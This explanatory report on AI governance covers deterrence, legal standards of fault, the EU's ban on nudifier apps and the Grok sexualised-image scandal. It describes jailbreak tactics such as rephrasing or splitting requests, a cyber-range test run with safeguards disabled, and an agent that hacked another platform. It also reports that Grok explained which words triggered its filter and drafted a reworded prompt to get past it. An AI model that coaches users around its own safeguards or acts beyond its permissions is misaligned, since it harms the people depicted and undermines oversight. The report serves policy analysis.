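# Governance in AI safety: deterring reckless or malicious development and deployment without safeguards

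## What governance means in AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One common division of the work is between technical research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and governance, which aims to deter people from building, releasing or using AI in dangerous ways. Governance in this sense acts on companies, officials and users, mostly through laws, penalties and control over access. It is a separate task because a developer with every technical tool it needs can still release a system without using them.

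Jones (2024) clearly states this division in *What is AI alignment?*, an introductory article for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. He starts from a deliberately loose goal, making AI go well, and breaks it into five narrower problems. He does not present his labels as authoritative. He says that researchers use them differently, and that some organisations attach words like "safety" to their work to look more careful than they may be.

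Alignment, the first of the five, means making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. A medical image classifier that looks for rulers in the picture instead of signs of disease has an alignment problem, as does a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear. Capabilities concern whether a system succeeds at what it is trying to do. A house-price estimator that tries to predict prices but does it so badly that its owner loses a fortune has a capabilities problem. Moral philosophy asks which intentions would be good ones to give an AI. Jones observes that people have argued about the word "good" for millennia and that their interests conflict. Resilience means preparing everything else to cope with AI. For example, if AI makes cyberattacks easier, resilience includes repairing vulnerable systems, keeping an organisation running during an attack and speeding up its recovery.

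BlueDot Impact's article defines governance as "deterring harmful development or use of AI systems". Jones gives two examples of its failure. One is the reckless or malicious development of dangerous AI, where recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The other is deploying a system without safeguards against serious misuse. He relates three of his five problems through the metaphor of steering: alignment provides the tools to steer AI, moral philosophy determines where to steer it, and governance ensures that people steer it there.

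The comparison to a driver is useful, but it involves only one person, and the second example of failure involves both a developer and a user. A company that releases a model without safeguards may not intend any harm, but someone else uses the model to cause it. Governance therefore has to change the choices of a developer who could have foreseen the misuse and of a user who intends it, and measures that work on one may not affect the other.

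Deterrence also requires that a developer has a choice and can roughly foresee what might follow from it. A penalty could not have improved the decisions of a developer who took every reasonable care and was still surprised by a bad outcome, so the law needs tests of fault to separate bad luck from recklessness.

### The jailbreak, a case that fits three boxes

Some problems don't fit neatly under one of the five headings. Jones's example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for code to break into a hospital's network, and the model refuses. He then rephrases the request, or splits it into harmless-looking steps, and the model writes the code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that both methods still sometimes work.

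On Jones's analysis, this is an alignment failure because the developer intended the model to follow its standing instructions and it did not. It is also a governance failure because nothing deterred the man from trying. Finally, it is a resilience failure because a jailbreak might hardly matter if the harm it could lead to were limited, for instance if the hospital had already fixed the vulnerability that the code exploits. The developer's engineers would address the first failure, the police or the regulator the second, and the hospital's IT staff the third.

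The governance diagnosis seems to me to need one more person than Jones gives it.

He names only the user. But the developer also chose to release a model that complies with this sort of prompt, and that choice can fall under his second example of failure if the safeguards were weak enough. What counts as weak enough is a matter of degree, because no developer has safeguards that always hold. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. The problem remained a year later, when *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quoted OpenAI as having seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its newest models, after which OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

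The jailbreak also shows why "alignment" is too narrow a name for the technical side. A separate filter can read and block the model's answer without changing the model's goals. The broader term "technical control" covers all technical methods that make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and permit, including filters and monitoring.

### The narrow and the wide sense

Many writers use "governance" to mean much more than deterrence. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* adopts an earlier definition that covers the study and shaping of "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" affecting how people research, develop, deploy and use AI. Governance in this sense aims to help the world choose what role advanced AI should have and manage the transition. It includes proposals for new international research hubs, which may be worthwhile even if they don't deter anyone.

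A country can have a good deal of governance in the wide sense and little in the narrow one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The results are not meant as a ranking, and public documents are limited evidence of what a government can do. But deterrence relies on the areas where most countries were weaker, because a regulator that cannot check what a developer did, and does not hear when something goes wrong, will find little to punish.

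The narrow sense also leaves out some risks. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last group includes job losses and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. Such harms can come from millions of lawful decisions, with no culprit to deter. The advantage of the narrow sense is that evidence can show whether the prospect of a penalty or an obstacle changed what someone did.

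### The basic terms

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when a system gives a faulty medical recommendation or an automated agent deletes the wrong files. Governance can deter misuse by influencing the user or the developer. For accidents, it can deter only carelessness, usually the developer's.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, for instance, applied the phrase to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The World Internet Conference writers define the frontier by capability and set no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. This complicates drafting rules, because a model can drop behind the frontier within months without becoming any less dangerous.

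Deployment means making an AI system available for use, whether to the public or inside the company that built it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI took precautions before expanding its own staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more tightly, and built a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them.

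Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. These models have benefits, especially for researchers and companies with little money. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring.

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing AI models or make misuse harder. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter inputs and outputs and track use after release, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. Identity checks limit who may use sensitive features, and developers ban users whom they catch through monitoring. Because each safeguard can fail, developers combine several, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. Many frontier developers also publish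 a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards they will apply at each level of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment penalizes an act afterwards, such as with a fine, a lawsuit or a prison sentence. It depends on finding the culprit and on the culprit having something to lose. A company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full penalty or damages, has no reason to fear the part it cannot pay. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it hard to carry out. It suits cases such as an anonymous user in another country, whom a court is unlikely to reach.

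A single rule can deter through both punishment and denial. If a law fines companies for releasing dangerous models without safeguards, companies avoid the fine by building refusals and filters, which deny malicious users what they want.

### What a model can do without its safeguards

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which made it clearer how much depends on those filters. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and has stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems.

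Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI, the UK institute behind the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

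The result has serious limits. No human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infobae describes separate tests in which no model managed to attack a fully protected target. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a statement about the models, which might do better with more money or better supporting software, but it is less convincing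 about real networks, given the misconfigured router and the lack of defenders.

The model was tested with its safeguards off, which matters for governance because that is the model the public would get if a developer deployed it without safeguards. It is also close to what anyone can make from an open-weight model. AISI has found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's tests and safeguards, is dated 17 November 2026. If the same gap held, an open-weight model with cyber ability similar to GPT-6.2's would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That is a rough extrapolation from two models, and the gap could widen again.

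GPT-6.2 Astra is already on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* noted that two weeks earlier OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use a model of comparable cyber ability, and concluded that anyone probing a bank's customer portal now has such a tool. The article leaves out the stricter default limits that OpenAI put on the new model, which Infobae reports make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. An ordinary customer therefore gets much less than the institute's testers had, though someone who can jailbreak the model may get a good deal closer.

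## What counts as reckless, malicious or lacking safeguards

A successful jailbreak does not prove that the developer did anything wrong, so courts and regulators need ways to distinguish careful, careless and malicious developers. Criminal law has terms for what people wanted and knew. Civil law has a rough formula for the separate question of whether they took enough care, and the European Union has had a written test for it since December 2026.

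### Four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has influenced the culpability provisions of 25 US states, by the count in England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code recommends that legislatures drop words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, and use only four terms. From most to least blameworthy, these are purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

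Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning model, and criminals use it to phone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices and ask for money. Under section 2.02 of the Code, the company acts purposely if the fraud is its "conscious object", for instance because the founder built the tool for fraud gangs and takes a share of the proceeds. It acts knowingly if it would prefer honest customers but is practically certain that the fraud will happen. For example, it might see the gangs at work in its logs every day and leave their accounts open because they pay.

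A company is reckless if it "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Suppose an engineer shows the chief executive before launch that anyone could use the company's product to clone a stranger's voice from a short clip. If the chief executive understands the danger but launches anyway to be ready for a trade fair, the company is reckless. If the chief executive should have been aware of the same risk but was not, because nobody at the company had thought about who might buy the product, the company is negligent.

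Recklessness and negligence under the Code both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so small lapses don't count. The risk must also be unjustifiable. A clinic that uses voice cloning to help patients who are losing their speech knows that someone might steal the recordings, but it has a good reason to accept some risk.

"Malicious" development, as Jones uses the term, most closely matches purpose, though many people would also apply the word to the company that watches the gangs at work and takes their money.

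These grades can reward a company for not testing its model. If two companies release the same dangerous model, the one that tested it and saw the danger is reckless, while the one that skipped the tests is at most negligent. Where a statute does not specify a grade of fault, the Code sets the minimum at recklessness, so the company that skipped the tests would not be guilty. The Code partly closes this gap for offences that require knowledge of a fact, because it counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. A manager who cancels the last round of tests because the early results looked bad may therefore "know" what the model can do, but one who never ordered any tests may not, which is a good argument for making testing a separate legal duty.

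The knowledge needed to recognise a risk may also be spread across several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how people will use it. Another firm adapts the model for a particular purpose, and the final user knows that purpose but may not know about the failures. Each could be honestly unaware of a risk that would have been obvious to someone with all the information.

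Reed and colleagues think agents, AI systems that choose their own means to a goal, make this worse. Legal responsibility for a tool depends on which risks its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took, and an agent's behaviour is hard to foresee. Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated user mainly responsible, but would assign some responsibility to developers and intermediaries according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

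A developer can foresee that an agent might attack a network without predicting how it would get in, so the problem of foresight is easy to overstate. Reed and colleagues themselves cite a press report from July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform. A developer of similar agents could hardly claim now that it had never thought of the possibility.

### The Hand formula

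The Code's definitions don't settle which precautions a reasonable developer would take. Judge Learned Hand gave American civil law a well-known way to think about this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The owner is negligent if it omits the precaution even though

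B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The useful comparison is then between the cost of the precaution and the expected harm that it prevents:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L.

Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $20 million a year (1% of $2 billion) to $4 million. The filter prevents $16 million of expected harm for $5 million, so a reasonable developer would install it. A second $5 million filter that halves the remaining chance to 0.1% would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so the formula does not require it.

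The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Suppose the yearly chance of the harm was 0.3% rather than 1%, and the first filter still removes four-fifths of it. The filter now prevents $4.8 million of expected harm, slightly less than its $5 million cost, and the developer may leave it out. There is no long record of $2 billion AI disasters to show which probability is right. The burden also includes costs to users. If the filter turns away honest users and costs them $12 million a year in lost work, the total burden is $17 million, which exceeds the $16 million of expected harm the filter would prevent even at 1%.

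A developer that dislikes the answer can therefore adjust its estimates until the filter looks too expensive. This is harder to do convincingly after an accident if a court can compare the new estimates with what the developer's staff wrote before the launch.

Hand's formula is a test for civil negligence, which does not require the "gross deviation" described in the Model Penal Code. Under the formula, leaving out a $5 million filter that prevents $16 million of harm is negligent. If the filter cost $50,000, leaving it out would look much more like a gross deviation. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm without proof of fault, so the court does not need to make this calculation.

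### The EU's test for missing safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines missing safeguards, but only for AI systems that produce two kinds of material. It amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers agreed on the regulation's ban on nudifier apps after an outcry over non-consensual nudes from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

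Point (ba) of Article 5(1) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material and makes an exception where national law provides a defence, such as for authorities investigating crimes or people testing whether a system complies with the ban.

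Article 5(1a) narrows the ban so that a provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service) breaks it in only two situations.

One case is a system whose **intended purpose** is to produce the prohibited material, such as an app that its maker advertises as a way to undress photographs of classmates. This is close to the Code's idea of purpose, but here it refers to what the product is for. If a provider intends its app for sexual images of consenting adults, recital 12 of the regulation's explanatory preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

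The other situation is **missing safeguards**, and it matters more for general image, video and audio tools. It has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
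- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome, even under foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or that people report.

A provider is not in breach just because its system can produce such an image. Recital 12 states that the ban should not stop providers from developing that technical capability. But preventing such images is probably not enough to comply. On a natural reading of the text, a company with a good filter but no way of acting on complaints would not meet all of the article's requirements.

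Recital 12 also gives examples of suitable measures. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, design prompts safely and control outputs. They can put guardrails on prompts while the system is running, classify and filter content, restrict how people may use the system, and detect abuse. They can also set up a notice-and-action mechanism, which lets people report material for the provider to act on. Usage restrictions are only one of these measures, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, infers that a provider would struggle to defend contract terms as its only safeguard.

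Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. "Demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence that its measures work, so an untested filter is not enough. "Sufficiently reduce" sounds more lenient than the article's "reliably prevent". The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so a provider should be wary of relying on the softer wording. Still, no provider could comply if "reliably" meant "always".

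The missing-safeguards test resembles negligence because it depends on what the provider could reasonably have foreseen, not on what it actually foresaw. By contrast, the ban covers a deployer (the Act's word for someone who uses a system) only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so it does not cover accidental generation or lawful work with a badly protected system. This seems a sensible way to divide responsibility for a jailbreak between provider and deployer. As William Fry points out, the Act also places no obligations on private individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons, so their conduct is mostly a matter for national criminal law.

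On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to a Romanian news report, *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, they explain how the bans apply and add to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices. The existing guidelines date from February 2025, before the new bans existed, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains that they are non-binding. The new draft may become a useful guide to the Commission's thinking, but the Commission can still change it, so for now the article and its recitals are a firmer basis for a compliance decision.

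The same test could work for other kinds of misuse, such as a law covering attacks on company networks instead of intimate images. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range, such attacks would be foreseeable and reproducible, at least on networks like that one. The remaining dispute would be whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The EU has not extended the new ban in this way.

### A filter that users defeat

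If a man gets past an image filter by writing his request in Welsh, that one success shows little about the company's care, provided the company tested the filter in many languages and nobody had reported the trick. Two months later, the trick is all over a public forum and the company has received forty complaints. Although the filter hasn't changed, the company is now at least reckless if it does nothing, because it knows about the problem. The company may even be practically certain that the abuse will continue.

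The EU's test is similar. Recital 12 requires providers to take account of foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't involve significant technical modification, and to make reasonable corrections when they learn of new ones. A provider that still controls its system, for instance by offering it through a website, has more ways to do this, and the recital suggests that it track cases of misuse.

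What "reliably" means also depends on how many attempts a user gets. If a filter blocks 99% of prohibited requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image. A company that bans the account after ten attempts cuts this to just under 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and open new accounts, but a developer that reports only the rate per attempt leaves out the important effect of repeated attempts.

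### An open-weight model whose safeguards can be stripped

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. The European Union's recital takes some account of this by making the corrections required of a provider depend on its release strategy, "such as open-source releases". This could be read as a concession to open-weight developers, though a developer that can't correct a model after release also has more reason to take care beforehand, for instance by removing sexual images from the training data.

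The regulation sets no threshold in hours, money or skill for "significant technical modification", and a developer's responsibility depends largely on how that phrase is read. If a specialist needs weeks to remove the model's refusals, the developer can fairly argue that it isn't responsible for the resulting images, but that argument is weak if a teenager can do it by following a ten-minute guide. Article 5 covers AI systems, whereas the Act treats general-purpose AI models as a separate category. A developer that published only the weights could therefore argue that it had not supplied a system, but someone who built an undressing app from them could not.

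Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU rules to cover "gateway" sites, which direct visitors to image-generation tools, and the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, and found 22 members on gateway pages. The audit supports acting against gateway sites, but it is weaker evidence for covering the misuse of open-weight models because it does not show how many of the images came from them.

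### A model used only inside the company

A company might withhold a model from the public but let its own staff use it without the usual refusals. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market or put them into service there. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use, so keeping the system in-house does not automatically exempt it. But the Act also has exemptions for research, which may cover a prototype still in testing. If the company is in California and neither the system nor its output reaches Europe, the Act is unlikely to apply.

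The more general standards fit this case better. Under the Model Penal Code, a manager can be reckless about a model that no customer sees, because an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or an agent could get out of its test environment. Under Hand's formula, having fewer users lowers the probability of harm, but removing the refusals raises it. Isolated research environments and monitoring, which OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, are examples of precautions to weigh in that calculation.

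### A firm that matches the industry's weakest practice

Other firms' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but a company with poor safeguards can be at fault even if its competitors have nothing better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio, which would have brought them a weather warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found these owners at fault because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

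This defence is even weaker under the EU test. A provider has to match the state of the art, which the weakest firm in the industry by definition does not. Matching it may not be enough either, since the recital also requires that the measures demonstrably work. If the best available filter still let through a large share of prohibited requests, a provider that used it could remain in breach and would have to withhold the feature until someone built a better filter.

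Criminal recklessness is harder to establish, because it is difficult to call a company's conduct a gross deviation when most of its competitors behave the same way. If all of them weaken their safeguards, a standard based on common practice also becomes weaker.

### Are these standards too vague?

Developers can reasonably object that these terms are vague. The missing-safeguards test uses "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably", "foreseeable" and "significant", and the recital adds "state of the art". None of these gives an engineer a target, such as the share of prohibited requests that a filter must block. A cautious company may block lawful material as well, including medical images and artistic nudes that the regulation expressly exempts, while a less scrupulous one may launch with weak safeguards and hope to argue later that they were adequate.

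Defenders of open-ended standards reply that if the standard were a fixed number, a company could tune its filter to pass the official test while leaving obvious gaps elsewhere, and the number would go out of date as attackers and filters improved. Courts have long applied "reasonable" to drivers and doctors without specifying every precaution in advance, and many cases are easy to decide. For example, a general image tool that can undress a photograph on request, with no filter, no record of testing and no way to report abuse, fails on any plausible reading of "reasonable".

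Companies can also make meeting the standard part of their routine compliance work. William Fry advises providers to keep a documented assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and tests, and a process for acting on reports of misuse. Official guidance can reduce the remaining doubt. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to a person who reasonably relied on an official interpretation of the law that later proved wrong. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do not offer that much protection, but clear worked examples would still help.

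The reply is convincing for intimate images, because testers can measure how often a filter fails and regulators will soon have complaints to learn from. It is less convincing for rare and catastrophic misuse, where the probabilities are guesses and a court may have no earlier case to consult. For such misuse, regulators would do better to specify some minimum precautions before release and update them as the models change.

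## Cases of AI released or tested without adequate safeguards

The image editor in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented recent case of a company releasing an AI tool without adequate safeguards. It is well documented because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, a social network that xAI also owned at the end of 2025, and outsiders could count them. Tools for deliberate abuse are harder to study. When an AI agent escapes from a test inside a laboratory, the public mostly depends on what the laboratory discloses.

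### What Grok let people do

Grok has its own account on X, and users can ask it to alter a picture. On 29 December 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), Musk announced that users could edit any image on the platform with a single click. This included other people's photographs, and users didn't need their consent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

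Users asked Grok to edit real photographs of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. Grok posted the results publicly on X, where many of the victims had accounts.

People made fake sexual images of real people before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work to make than still images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Grok's, but the difference in effort is itself important. People had to seek out Mr. Deepfakes, whereas Grok's users needed only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt on a site they already had open.

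### Which safeguards were missing

The most obvious missing safeguard was a block on undressing real people. X's terms of service prohibited non-consensual sexual images, but until mid-January Grok's account would still edit photos of strangers to put them in bikinis on request. There was also no effective check on consent. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*, investigators for the US state of Virginia later tested Grok with their own account and said that users were never asked whether the people in their pictures were real or had agreed.

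On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers knew, even when it looks like an admission, because the model may have just produced a plausible apology.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the xAI team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. Headcount is a crude measure, and X had its own safety staff, but two or three people could hardly test an image editor in dozens of languages, watch for new ways to misuse it and handle complaints.

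The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports under the Act and that none of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. X could argue that Grok is a separate product that doesn't belong in a report about a social network. That argument is hard to sustain for the Grok account on X, where people made and shared the pictures without leaving the platform, but more plausible for Grok's separate website and app. The European Commission is also investigating the omission of Grok.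 Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that X had to send it a dedicated risk assessment before adding Grok features with a critical impact on the platform's risks.

### Careless or reckless?

It is hard to believe that nobody at xAI had thought about people using Grok to undress others in pictures. If nobody had, the company would be at most negligent under the *Model Penal Code*. But *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, lists in its bibliography a 404 Media report from May 2025, seven months before the flood of such images, headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". xAI had also promoted a "spicy mode", which Oregon's complaint describes as a menu preset that turned generated pictures into sexualised video clips,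 so the company had good reason to ask who would appear in them.

A press report doesn't prove that the people who approved the editor had read it, and no court has yet decided what they knew. But Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, had already contacted X by 6 January, when *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described a backlash from governments around the world. From then on, the company could not plausibly claim ignorance, and its failure to introduce a block looks more deliberate with each further day.

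X blamed its users in a November 2026 statement, in which its safety team said that people who made sexual images of minors had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That was surely true of some users, and 404 Media reported in January on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok. But X's explanation is weak for the first days, when users got altered pictures in enormous numbers with simple text prompts and the safeguards did little to stop them.

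### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. This figure, the most quoted in the affair, is based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account published between 29 December and 8 January.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then classified each image by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. Red Hot Cyber reports an F1 score of 95% for the model. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of images deserving a flag that received one. CCDH staff also checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the subject was clearly a minor.

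The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. In the sample, 12,995 images were sexualised and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling up to all the posts gives

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 23,338

and, by the same calculation, about 3 million sexualised images of people of any age. Each of the 101 images therefore stands for about 231 others. Chance alone could have put somewhat more or fewer of them in the sample, and a standard 95% margin for a count of 101 runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images in total. The hand check also works in only one direction. It removes adults whom the model mistook for children, but it can't recover children whom the model missed.

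The content of the images has caused more confusion than the sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted people in sexual positions, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and images of sexual fluids. A photorealistic picture of a woman in a bikini would count even if she had asked for it. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs from people Grok had invented, or establish who had consented. It also did not determine which images were illegal. Vergnolle's statement that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material presents an estimate as a minimum and treats a broad category of images as a legal one.

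The New York Times estimated a lower total. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of the total, or at least 1.8 million images. CCDH's 65% also includes men and children and comes from a broader analysis, so the two results don't conflict.

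X was slow to remove images Grok had already posted. Of the 101 images in the sample that appeared to show children, 29 were still public on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct URLs after the posts containing them were gone.

### What officials did and what X changed

X tightened the tool in stages, and each stage followed some official action.

| Official action | Restriction that followed | What still worked |
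|---|---|---|
| Ofcom contacts X on 5 January and sets a deadline of 9 January; the UK's data protection regulator contacts X and xAI on 7 January | 8 or 9 January: only paying users can make images through Grok's account on X | Paying users can still undress people; Grok's website stays open to everyone |
| Ofcom opens a formal investigation on 12 January | 14 January: nobody can use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothes | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X; sexual images on the app and website |
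| The European Commission opens an investigation on 26 January and the UK data protection regulator on 3 February; Ofcom audits Grok on X in February and March and keeps talking to the company | By 14 October: users with UK internet addresses can't make, view or share pornography with the separate Grok service's image tools | Grok is still inconsistent in tests by Virginia's investigators, reported in November |

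The January dates come mainly from Ofcom (2026) and the law firm RPC's guide, *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). The New York Times dates the first restriction to 8 January, while Engadget dates it to 9 January. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and by 22 January, countries including India and the United States had started investigations.

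The first restriction considerably reduced the number of images, Conger and colleagues report, but paying users could still use Grok to undress people. Futurism noted on 9 January that the web version was still making extremely graphic images for free. X went further on 14 January with two rules, described in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country, and Grok would stop generating new pictures of real people in such clothing where those pictures are illegal.

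A week later, Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis on X, but the Times found that its app and website still let people make sexual content in private. However, Ofcom said in an October statement that the company had also restricted the separate Grok service in January, to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. Both accounts can be true if the restriction applied only in some places, came after the Times had finished testing, or didn't work well.

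Later tests support the last explanation, at least in part. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* describes a Reuters test from February, in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users had told it that the people in them did not consent. Virginia's investigators found that Grok sometimes blocked a request and then carried out much the same request when it was reworded. When they asked why it had refused, Grok explained what had triggered the filter, drafted a new prompt and carried it out. The investigators' findings come from the state's complaint against the company, and no court has examined them yet. If they are accurate, the chatbot was helping users get around its own filter, which a basic test before release should have caught.

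According to SDP Noticias' *X responde a la polémica por imágenes sexuales de menores*, X says it has kept improving its response as users change their tactics. The company described classifiers that examine prompts, action against accounts that try to make sexual images of minors, and reports to the authorities.

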